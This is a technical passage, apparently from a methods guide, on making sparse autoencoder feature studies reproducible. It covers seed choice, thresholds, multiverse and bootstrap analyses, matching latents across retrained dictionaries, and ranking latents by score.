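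Researchers can select a lucky seed without intending to cheat. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) suggests that they may be searching for one whenever they adjust a model and rerun it, because each adjustment also changes the effect of the random numbers. The possible gains are large enough to be mistaken for real progress. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), image classifiers averaged 94.42% accuracy, but some exceeded 95% because of the seed alone.

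When a study makes claims about a network's features, it is better to name the seeds in advance and report the results for all of them. A latent that appears with one seed in ten is weaker evidence about the network than one that appears with all ten, and reporting only the favourable seed hides which of these happened. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting, which is reasonable for someone who wants the best possible model and will measure it on fresh data, because the winning model is the one people will use.

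### Which thresholds to record

The record for each threshold should include the value, the reason for it, whether the researcher set it before seeing the results, and the results under other reasonable values.

| Threshold | Why it matters | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cut-off: how large an activation counts as "active" | Weak activations may have a different meaning from strong ones | Count any activation above zero, then only those above 10% of the latent's maximum |
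| Frequency filter: how often a latent must be active | Very rare latents give too little data to test, but may be the most specific | Halve and double the minimum |
| Number of candidates kept | It decides which latents get a test and how many tests the correction must cover | Keep 256 or 1,024 instead of 512 |
| Score cut-off | It sets the length of the final list | Target a false discovery rate of 5% or 20% instead of 10% |
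| Minimum effect size | With enough data, a trivial difference is statistically significant | Halve and double the minimum |
| Matching similarity: how close two decoder directions must be to count as the same feature | A loose rule makes features look more reproducible | Use 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7 |

The effect size should have its own threshold. With 4,096 sentences, half of them positive, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations between the class means is enough for p < 0.05. A latent with a difference that small would be almost useless for telling the classes apart.

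A study that uses a rule to set its score cut-off should record both the rule and the resulting value. Enkhbayar's target of 10% gave a cut-off of 0.158, and the highest-scoring rejected latent, at 0.157, scored almost the same as the lowest-scoring selected ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* states a cut-off of 0.7 for matching similarity and also tests a stricter rule that pairs latents one to one, which matched almost the same set.

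Some researchers rank features across several thresholds instead of relying on one. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, searched for latents related to concepts such as civility in public comments. They fitted classifiers with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 candidates kept, and ranked each latent by its median position across the fits, which favours latents that do well however many are kept. They then picked the final latents by hand, looking for descriptions that matched the concept. Fixing a seed doesn't make this manual step reproducible, so a second team would need the full ranked list and a reason for each latent passed over.

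### Running the alternatives

Suppose that a sentiment search involves five choices with three options each:

- summarise each sentence by its last token, the average over tokens or the maximum
- require a latent to be active on at least 0.5%, 1% or 2% of sentences
- keep the top 256, 512 or 1,024 candidates
- score them by difference in means, a rank test or a classifier weight
- target a false discovery rate of 5%, 10% or 20%

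There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to run this search. If each had a 5% chance of selecting a given irrelevant latent, we would expect about 12 of them to select it. A researcher who ran only one of those 12 would not know that the other 231 did not select it.

Running all 243 analyses is often practical, since the language model processes the sentences only once and the rest is arithmetic on saved activations. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis, and Mahale's study of circuits is a large example. A useful summary is the share of analyses that select each latent. The selection of a latent that appears in 15 of the 243 depends much more on the researcher's choices than the selection of one that appears in 230. If each analysis takes a lot of computation, changing one choice at a time requires only 11 runs (the original and ten alternatives), although this misses effects that appear only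 when two choices change together.

Agreement across the 243 analyses does not rule out chance, because they all use the same sentences, and a chance pattern in that sample can appear in most of them.

### The bootstrap and the Jaccard index

The bootstrap estimates how much the selection depends on the particular sample. The researcher draws 4,096 sentences at random with replacement from a data set of 4,096, so some sentences appear several times and about 37% do not appear. The researcher then reruns the whole selection, including the filters, on the new data set. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 lists of selected features.

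The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are. It is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two lists of ten latents that share seven have 13 different latents between them, so their index is 7/13, or about 0.54. The average index over all pairs of lists measures how stable the selection is.

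The index should be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random lists of 129 latents from 512 candidates would have an index of about 0.14, while two random lists of ten from 32,768 would almost always have an index of zero. The index also treats near-duplicates as different latents, so if one resample selects latent A from the earlier example and the next selects its twin B, this counts as complete disagreement. A high index doesn't show that the list is correct, because a confounded label can produce the same wrong list every time.

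### How much do selected circuits change?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied both tools to circuits. They selected circuit edges, which are connections between a network's components, and not latents, so their figures do not transfer directly to autoencoders. They made 100 bootstrap data sets for each of three tasks: working out which person in a sentence receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 overall, and it varied widely:

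| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | not given | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The circuit with the perfect score has only one edge under the default settings, which makes the score less impressive. The other seven circuits average 0.50, and none reached 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

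Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new data sets or paraphrased the prompts. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges, but the comparison may be confounded. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but on only 15% with new data sets, so the underlying data probably differed in other ways too.

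Changing the method while keeping the data fixed also had a large effect. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration selected 10 edges and another selected 28, with only 3 in common. The index was 0.09, out of a possible 0.36 given the circuits' different sizes. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts.

Part of the cause is that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, and that of the fast gradient-based approximation often exceeded its mean. When such scores are averaged and then cut off at a threshold, small changes in the data change which edges are listed. Searches for latents also average scores and apply a cut-off, so we should expect some of the same instability, but the amount has to be measured separately.

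Circuits with different edges may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

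Their tests could detect real differences. They trained small models to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that different components carried them out. The same tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The tests could still have missed very small differences, and they did not cover features inside components.

The consequences of a low Jaccard index therefore depend on the claim. Finding several interchangeable circuits is compatible with the claim that the network has some mechanism for copying, but counts against the claim that particular edges or latents are the mechanism. A good check is to measure both the overlap between lists and how well the list from one resample performs on data left out of that resample.

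### A record that another team could run from

The following record describes a hypothetical sentiment search. It is short enough to fit on a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The latent's activation is associated with the sentiment label. Null: its distribution is the same for positive and negative sentences |
| Model and site | Pythia-70M (deduplicated), residual stream after layer 3; exact version of the weights |
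| Dictionary | Public autoencoder with 32,768 latents; release name and file checksum. Not retrained, so the claim covers this dictionary only |
| Data | SST-2 film reviews: 4,096 sentences for selection and 2,048 others for the final check; list of sentence numbers |
| Seeds | Sampling 11, split 12, label shuffles 13, bootstrap 14, descriptions 15 |
| Computing | 32-bit precision, batch size 32, processor type and number, software versions, deterministic setting on |
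| Filters | Maximum activation over tokens; active (above zero) on at least 1% of sentences; top 512 by average activation |
| Score and cut-off | Difference in means, in standard deviations; p-values from 10,000 label shuffles; false discovery rate of 10% by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure; minimum difference 0.2 |
| Alternatives | All 243 combinations listed above; share that select each latent |
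| Stability | 100 bootstrap data sets; average Jaccard index, chance level and selection frequency of each latent |
| Descriptions | Model name and version, prompt, passages shown, and every description it wrote |
| Failure | In the final check, the difference is below 0.2 or has the opposite sign |
| Saved files | Code, activations, scores for all 512 candidates, selected list |
| Timing | Date of each decision, and whether anyone had seen the results by then |

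Scores for the rejected candidates matter as much as those for the selected ones, because they let another researcher apply a different cut-off without repeating the experiment.

### Preregistration and deviations

Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated plan in a public registry, such as the one run by the Center for Open Science, before they see the results. Readers can then check which choices preceded the results. Most of the record above could serve as the plan.

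Preregistration allows the exploration that feature selection usually needs. Researchers can explore freely on one part of the data, then register the chosen latents, thresholds and failure rule before opening the part reserved for the final check. Registering a plan does not fix its flaws, such as a poor null hypothesis. Preregistration is also weaker in computational work, because an experiment may take only minutes and a researcher could run it privately before registering the plan. This is harder to do if someone else holds the final data or if new text is collected after the registration date.

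Plans often turn out to be unworkable, so researchers need room to deviate from them openly. They should report what changed, when, why, whether they had already seen any results, and, if possible, the outcome under the original plan. Suppose the 1% frequency filter leaves only 90 candidates and the researcher lowers it to 0.5%. Making this change before any scoring is unlikely to have biased the result. But if the researcher made it after the analysis with the original filter had selected no latents, any latents selected with the new filter are hypotheses to test on new data.

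## Checking whether features reappear after retraining

The recorded claim from the hypothetical sentiment search covers only one public dictionary. To support a claim about the language model itself, researchers retrain the autoencoder with new seeds and look for each selected latent in the new dictionaries.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 500 in another. Researchers match them by direction instead:

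1. Train several autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed. One of them, the anchor, contains the latents under test.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity between each anchor latent and every latent in the other dictionaries. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
3. Give each anchor latent a partner in every other dictionary. Nearest-neighbour matching takes the most similar latent. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
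4. Count a pair as a match if its cosine reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7.
5. Divide the number of retrained dictionaries that contain a match by the number of retrained dictionaries.

The result estimates the latent's reappearance probability. For an anchor latent with direction $d_i$ and $N$ retrainings, the nearest-neighbour version is

$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

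where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

To check whether a selection reappears, the researcher should also repeat the filtering and scoring in each new dictionary, because a latent can reappear there and still miss the score cut-off.

Nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm differ when the anchor contains two near-copies of a latent and the other dictionary contains only one. Nearest-neighbour matching gives both copies the same partner, while the Hungarian algorithm leaves one copy with a poor partner. Such differences seem rare at a cut-off of 0.7. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues found a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods matched.

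Unrelated directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, because the cosine between two random directions there has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, after which no latents matched. Still, two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart and have only about half of their squared length in common.

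Some details of the calculation can raise similarity scores without making the latents more alike. Some studies use the absolute value of the cosine, which counts opposite directions as a match even though latents in most autoencoders can only be positive. Similarity can also come from an offset that all the vectors share. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. Studies also differ in whether they count dead latents, which are never or almost never active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions hardly agree, and reports the average cosine, the share above 0.7 and a stricter share.

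### How many retrainings are enough

If a latent matches in all $n$ of $n$ retrainings, the exact 95% confidence interval for its reappearance probability runs from $0.025^{1/n}$ to 1.

| Result | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.16 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.63 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 |
| 72 of 72 | 0.95 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.96 |

A latent that matches in all five retrainings may still reappear only about half the time. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.7 would match in all five 17% of the time. If a latent matches in none of the five, the upper limit on its reappearance probability is still 0.52.

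These limits apply to a latent chosen before the matching. A fair estimate for latents picked because they matched five times out of five requires retraining with new seeds.

A few seeds give a more reliable estimate of consistency for a whole dictionary than for a single feature, because the dictionary's score is an average over thousands of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that two or three runs were enough for a stable average.

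When retraining is too expensive, a single run may be enough to predict which latents would reappear. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics, such as how often a latent is active and how large its activations are. Given one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-70M, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

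Such a classifier can fail on a new model if the statistics it uses aren't rescaled. It did worse than chance (41%) on GPT-2 with the scaling from Pythia, but reached 77% after the statistics were rescaled. These results also exclude latents that matched in only some of the retrainings, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

### Why published figures differ

Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on the output of one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward layers. They counted a latent as shared only if Hungarian matching gave it the same partner using the encoder directions as using the decoder directions, with both cosines at least 0.7. By this strict rule, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

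Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had good descriptions. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. A single training run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

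Song and colleagues argue that much higher consistency is achievable, and report a score of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Their score is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $m$ latents each:

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

This score is the mean cosine similarity across pairs, not the share of latents that match, so it can't be compared directly with 30% or 42%. For example, if 60% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the score would be 0.80, but only 60% of the latents would match at a cut-off of 0.7.

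The metric is only part of the explanation, because 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58. They used 16,384 latents, an eighth as many as the Llama dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. They also took activations from the residual stream and did not require the encoder directions to agree. They tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the most consistent one, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve and is probably higher than a typical result.

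Reproducibility also varies with how often a latent is active. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. The overall average can therefore be high even when the rare latents are unreliable.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found it more stable. Brzozowski and Chung mention different numbers of dead latents as a possible reason for the disagreement. This fits Song and colleagues' results, since their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active latents that lowered average stability.

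### Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2

The most detailed estimates for individual latents come from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. The seed changed only the starting weights, and every run received the data in the same order. They called a latent stable if its estimated reappearance probability was at least 0.95, and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

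By these definitions, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average reappearance probability was about 0.75. An appendix lists 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The shares also depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
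| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each token, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several limits.)

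ReLU was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Within TopK, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction and reduced stability. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-70M, where 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. But better reconstruction does not always mean lower stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

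The model and layer matter at least as much. For TopK dictionaries, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents. The share in one dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of the share in another.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable latents matter. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more when the reconstruction replaced its activations. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones.

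### More training data

In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell at first as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off near 8%.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well after training on much less data than its directions need to stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match features from autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with those from a reference trained on 500 million. As the training data increased, the share of features that matched rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU.

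Reconstruction quality barely changed over the same range. One ReLU dictionary trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.993 on how well the model predicted text from its reconstruction, compared with 0.995 for the reference. A researcher who relied on reconstruction quality to decide when to stop training could have stopped without knowing that most of the directions were still changing.

The matched shares might be even lower with independent seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began with the same weights.

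### The most important latents can be the least stable

Gerasimov and colleagues' removal test used random groups of latents, but researchers usually select from the top of a ranking. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for a random 50.

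The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction $v$ in the middle layers of the models studied. An autoencoder can rebuild an activation $av$ with one latent that points along $v$, or with two latents that point along $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt{2}$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both latents have an activation of $a/\sqrt{2}$, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. TopK training doesn't favor any particular $u$, so each seed ends up with a different one. Removing either latent leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled, which makes both look important.

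An L1 penalty distinguishes the two solutions because the pair's activations sum to $\sqrt{2}a$, while the single latent's activation is $a$. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that matched rose from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction barely changed.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output raised the matched share of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking had a similar effect without retraining, so it is worth trying whenever latents are ranked by the effect of removing them. Across the whole dictionary, though, the matched share stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the instability has other causes.

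These results are compatible with the GPT-2 removal test. The latents that share the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random group of unstable latents would include few of them.

### How a subspace can recur without its latents

Suppose that part of a network's activation varies within a plane. One autoencoder covers the plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane is a sum of non-negative multiples of two neighbouring latents from either set, so both autoencoders reconstruct it perfectly. But the closest latents from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match even though both autoencoders found the same plane.

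Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial data set to test this mechanism. They placed 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general directions and 20 within a single plane, and made each activation by adding eight features. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents corresponding to the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The part of an activation that lies in the plane can be described by two numbers, and many combinations of the 20 features give the same two numbers, so the reconstruction error can't show which combination was the real one.

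In GPT-2, unstable latents from different seeds also occupied much the same subspace. But this subspace was large. Its effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions the directions fill) was 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction, so the overlap is much weaker evidence than a recurring plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

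A shared subspace can also create false matches, because two random directions in a plane are within 46 degrees of each other about a quarter of the time. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidates, so most of their matches were probably genuine.

### Do matched latents have the same effect?

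Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that latents from two autoencoders can have the same decoder direction but never be active together, and that latents with decoder directions at right angles can have identical activation patterns. Both can happen even when the autoencoders reconstruct perfectly.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have similar effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its Hungarian match in a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. None of 4,608 randomly matched pairs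 passed.

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 41%, 21% and 11% of the pairs above that cut-off failed in the three settings.

A formula for the difference at the layer of the edit helps explain why. Let $c$ be the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation sizes. The squared difference between what the two latents add to the layer, relative to the size of the first, is

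$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. It can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore cannot meet the 0.25 limit, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Checking the formula against this limit correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs, without running the later layers. Li's pass rates may not hold for language models, but the formula applies to any autoencoder.

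A cut-off of 0.7 is reasonable for checking whether a similar direction reappears. A researcher who wants to claim that removing the feature would have the same effect in another dictionary should use a stricter rule that includes the activations, or compare the effects directly.

### A defect or a choice between bases

Song and colleagues argue that feature instability undermines reproducibility, and that studies should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes a similar recommendation.

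Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, regard instability as a natural result of how networks represent some concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves or surfaces. An autoencoder can cover a curve with latents that are each active on one stretch of it, and autoencoders trained with different seeds may divide the curve at different places. These divisions can be equally valid, just as different sets of axes can describe the same plane. On this view, researchers should interpret the latents that cover a curve as a group.

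Each view is right about some cases. Undertrained dictionaries and the cancelling pairs in Delisle and Tan's study look like defects, since more data or a small change to the training makes many directions agree. The plateau near 8% is easier to explain as a choice the data don't determine, although a limitation of the training method could also produce it.

An artificial example from Song and colleagues shows why a low consistency score is hard to interpret. When they trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 true features, the learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because each had found the features and filled its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the dictionaries matched the true features at 0.75 and each other at 0.60, and they were missing most of the features. Nobody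 knows how many features a real language model has, so we can't tell from the score alone which situation applies.

There is also some evidence that a second dictionary does not simply rearrange the same content. For latents without a close match, Li tried to reproduce the effect of removing them with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 such pairs, and this worked for at most 11 of them.

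Whatever the cause, an unstable latent is weak evidence about the network, but it may still be useful. A latent that reliably detects legal citations in one dictionary does so even if other dictionaries lack it.

### Remedies

To keep the latents that recur, Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents from several GPT-2 autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. On standard tests, its latents had slightly better descriptions (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing latents. Some latents also became less stable during the extra training, so the final dictionary needs its own check with new seeds.

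Pooling multiplies the compute needed for training, and it favours common latents because they are the most stable. Song and colleagues warn that relying on consistency could lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups or languages with little training text. Someone looking for a rare feature may be better off using more text that contains it.

Ensembles keep the latents from every run, including those that pooling would discard, so a search is less likely to miss a feature. But five dictionaries of 32,768 latents contain 163,840 candidates, many of them near-duplicates, and the correction for multiple tests has to cover every candidate.

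Anchored dictionaries tie each decoder direction to the data. The archetypal autoencoder, for example, builds its directions from averages of cluster centres. Earlier experiments had found it unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung traced this to starting every run with the same decoder directions. When they gave the runs different starting directions, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between nearest latents fell to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder that started from the same cluster centres each time was also more stable than the archetypal one.

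Stability means that two runs agree at the end of training, while stabilisation means that runs that start apart move closer together. Fixing the starting weights can produce stability without stabilisation, and that kind of stability is no evidence that the data favour the learned directions. A simple safeguard is to report how similar the dictionaries were before and after training.

A researcher can also report a subspace or a group of latents instead of a single latent. This suits concepts such as days of the week, but a large enough group will overlap with almost anything, so the report should give the number of dimensions, the overlap between seeds, and the overlap expected for a random subspace of the same size. When one latent splits into several, Suvorikova and colleagues' method estimates how much of its activity each counterpart accounts for. In one small model, two latents were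 both active on words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned about 99% of one latent's activity to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's total, a difference that a yes-or-no match would not have shown.

### Stable latents with wrong descriptions

A direction can reappear after retraining and still have the wrong description. Suppose a latent is active on exclamation marks, which are more common in the positive film reviews in a data set. A reader who sees only its strongest examples might label it "enthusiasm". If every new dictionary contains the same latent, and the reader describes it from the same reviews each time, the wrong label will reappear along with the direction.

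Automatic descriptions have the same weakness. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Similar latents therefore get similar descriptions, but both descriptions can be wrong.

High stability is some evidence that a latent reflects structure in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents when they used a GPT-2 with random weights. To test a latent's description, a researcher needs new text that separates the proposed concept from the alternatives. For example, enthusiastic reviews without exclamation marks and angry reviews full of them would separate enthusiasm from exclamation marks.

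## Ranking features and correcting for the number tested

A dictionary can contain thousands of latents that reappear after retraining, and most will be unrelated to the concept a researcher is looking for. To find the relevant ones, researchers score every latent against labelled texts and keep those with the highest scores. The number of latents they score affects how many they should keep and what they can claim about them.

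### Six common scores

Suppose a researcher has $n$ documents, each with a label $y_i$ of 1 (say, a positive review) or 0, and summarises a latent's activations over the tokens of document $i$ as one number $z_i$. Let $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_0$ be the averages in the two classes. The usual scores are:

- Mean activation, $\bar z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i$, which ignores the label.
- Mean difference, $D=\bar z_1-\bar z_0$.
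- Cohen's d, $d=D/s$, where $s$ is the latent's standard deviation within the classes.
- Correlation, $r=\dfrac{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$.
- Area under the ROC curve, $\mathrm{AUC}=P(Z_1>Z_0)+\tfrac12 P(Z_1=Z_0)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ are the activations on a random positive and a random negative document. It is 0.5 for a useless latent and 1 for one that separates the classes perfectly.
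- Probe coefficient, the weight $\beta_j$ in a classifier that uses many latents at once, $\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k z_k$. Researchers usually add an L1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero.

With equal numbers of documents in each class, ranking by the size of $d$, $r$ or the ordinary two-sample t statistic gives the same order, because $r=d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$ and $t=d\sqrt{n}/2$. Feldman and colleagues divided each latent's activations by their standard deviation before taking the mean difference. With balanced classes, this equals $2r$, so it also gives the same order.

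Without that step, the ranking depends on the scale of the activations. The raw mean difference is $2r$ times the latent's standard deviation, so it ranks latents that are often or strongly active higher. The slope of a line that predicts the label from a single latent is proportional to $r$ divided by the standard deviation, so it ranks latents with small or infrequent activations higher. Guo and colleagues point out that, for a single latent, rescaling turns one of these scores into the other, but the scaling factor differs between latents, so the rankings differ too. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a model for particle-detector data, the latent with the largest difference in mean activation was active on most inputs and did not pick out the target events.

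A latent's coefficient in a joint classifier also depends on which other latents are included. If two latents are near-copies, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and the choice may have little to do with the network. The coefficient also depends on how many latents are included, so Feldman and colleagues ranked latents by their median position across several fits.

The choice of score matters less when one latent clearly stands out. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word. Selecting them by their weight in an L1-penalised probe gave almost the same results as selecting them by the cosine similarity between their encoder direction and an ordinary probe.

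### Rare latents

Most of these scores rank rare latents near the bottom, even very specific ones. For example, a balanced set of documents might have two latents whose activation is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The rare one is active on 1% of positive documents and no negative ones, while the common one is active on 60% of positive documents and 40% of negative ones.

| Score | Rare latent | Common latent |
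|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's d | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Share of active documents that are positive | 100% | 60% |

The common latent ranks first on every score except the last. An L1-penalised probe would probably favour it too. If we start with a penalty large enough to set every weight to zero and then reduce it, the first latent to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest mean difference, or the largest correlation if the latents have been standardised.

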